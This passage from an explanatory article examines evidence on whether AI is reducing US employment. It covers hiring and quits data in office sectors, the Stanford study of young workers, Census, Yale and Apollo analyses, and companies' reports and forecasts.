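| Information | 83,000 | 78,000 | −6% | 79,000 | 73,000 | −8% |
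| Financial activities | 212,000 | 181,000 | −15% | 256,000 | 174,000 | −32% |
| Professional and business services | 1,092,000 | 955,000 | −13% | 1,134,000 | 954,000 | −16% |
| These three sectors together | 1,387,000 | 1,214,000 | −12% | 1,469,000 | 1,201,000 | −18% |
| All other sectors | 4,004,000 | 4,001,000 | 0% | 4,270,000 | 4,312,000 | +1% |

The July figures are preliminary and, unlike April's, not seasonally adjusted, but comparing them with July a year earlier removes most of the seasonal effect. In both months, the three office-based sectors accounted for the entire decline in hiring, as one would expect if AI were letting companies hire fewer office workers.

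Quits in these sectors also fell, from 882,000 in July 2025 to 627,000 in July 2026, a drop of 255,000, while hires fell by 268,000. Companies do much of their hiring to replace people who leave, so the fall in quits could account for nearly all of the fall in hires. The fall in hires may also have reduced quits, because people are less likely to quit when other companies are not hiring.

In July 2026, the three sectors had 1,201,000 hires and 1,187,000 departures of all kinds. Companies were replacing the people who left, so the sectors were not shrinking much through attrition, though AI may have kept them from growing.

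Recent job openings fit Simon's view less well. In October, openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that Irwin describes as among the most vulnerable to AI. But not every opening leads to a hire, and these estimates are volatile. The bureau reported 1,715,000 openings in professional and business services for April, then lowered the figure by 242,000 a month later.

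### Young workers and new graduates

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level employment. The Stanford researchers used monthly records from the payroll company ADP through September 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations remained stable.

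The 16% decline measures young people's employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, so it does not mean that one in six of them lost a job. If employment grows from 100 to 110 in less exposed occupations and falls from 100 to 92.4 in exposed ones, the relative decline is 16%, because 92.4 is 16% below 110, but only 7.6% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. Employers could have made that reduction without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people as others left or aged out of the group.

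The 16% estimate controls for shocks that affect a whole company, such as a fall in sales. The result also held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology companies and occupations that allow remote work. These checks make it less likely that pandemic over-hiring at technology companies or the spread of remote work fully explains the result. The declines were concentrated where AI automates work instead of helping people do it.

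Critics have focused on when the decline began. Two papers that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared eight months later. AI cannot have caused a decline that began before companies had useful AI tools. In response, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls and found that the entry-level decline became notable only in 2024. That timing fits AI much better, but it also means that the early part of the fall, which made the original graphs so striking, probably had other causes.

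*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, examines the question by college major. For new graduates in the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

Grouping people by major can capture losses that grouping them by occupation misses. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as a retail worker in occupational data and as employed in the unemployment rate. Data grouped by major keep the graduate in the exposed group and show the lower salary. The finding is also consistent with a broader worsening of the job market for recent graduates, whose unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

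Studies that cover workers of all ages have mostly found that AI has had no effect on employment. The Yale Budget Lab's newest analysis, from October 14, 2026, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). An earlier analysis found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations.

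Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first report on the subject, in which researchers examined how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They found a broadly stable labor market, whereas AI automation at scale should have reduced the share of workers in the most exposed jobs.

The Yale and Stanford results can both be right. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workers in an occupation, and their number falls by 16% while everyone else stays, total employment in the occupation falls by 1.3%. A study of the whole labor market could easily miss that decline, even though it is serious for someone looking for a first job.

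The disagreement over wages is harder to resolve. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measured exposure to AI by how people used Anthropic's model Claude, and tested whether wages and employment changed differently in highly exposed occupations than in others after 2023. Real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the exposed occupations, but there was no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay.

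The difference in age groups could explain why only the Stanford researchers found a fall in employment, but not why only Edlich and Slok found an effect on pay. Edlich and Slok assume that wages in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, a strong assumption for a period that includes the pandemic. They also found the largest decline, 24.3%, among service workers and no significant effect among top earners. This is hard to reconcile with the usual expectation that AI mainly affects well-paid office work, so another cause may be involved.

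### What companies report and expect

Companies that use AI generally do not report that it has reduced their staff. In Census Bureau survey data that SIEPR summarizes, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. A large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records found that AI changed how people spent their time at work but not their employment, hours or earnings.

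Simon also co-wrote a study that skeptics often cite as evidence that AI adds jobs. With Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens of the expense-management company Ramp, she found that employment at firms that adopted business AI tools grew by 10% in the two years after adoption. The firms that spent the most on AI per employee drove the result. The Irish Times describes the finding as 10% more hiring, but SIEPR describes it as growth in employment, which also depends on how many people leave.

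This finding does not show that AI creates jobs across the economy. Companies that expect to grow are more likely to buy new tools, and growing companies may take customers and workers from shrinking competitors. Ramp's clients are also disproportionately technology firms.

The results of a before-and-after comparison also depend on when it starts. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) warns that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI. If a company freezes hiring while it decides which AI tools to buy and then resumes, the comparison will make adoption look good for employment. Simon's two positions are therefore compatible, since AI could be slowing hiring overall while the companies that use it most continue to grow.

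Executives' forecasts seem similarly mild. In a February 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years. Across total US employment, that would be about 1.1 million jobs, or 32,000 a month. By comparison, employers attributed an average of about 13,000 announced cuts a month to AI from January through November 2026.

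A forecast that skeptics cite as reassuringly small implies about 32,000 lost jobs a month, more than twice as many as the Challenger figures that alarmed people. That is still only about 2% of normal layoffs. Employers could probably shed that many jobs by not replacing some of the roughly three million people who quit each month, in which case the losses would not appear in the layoff statistics.
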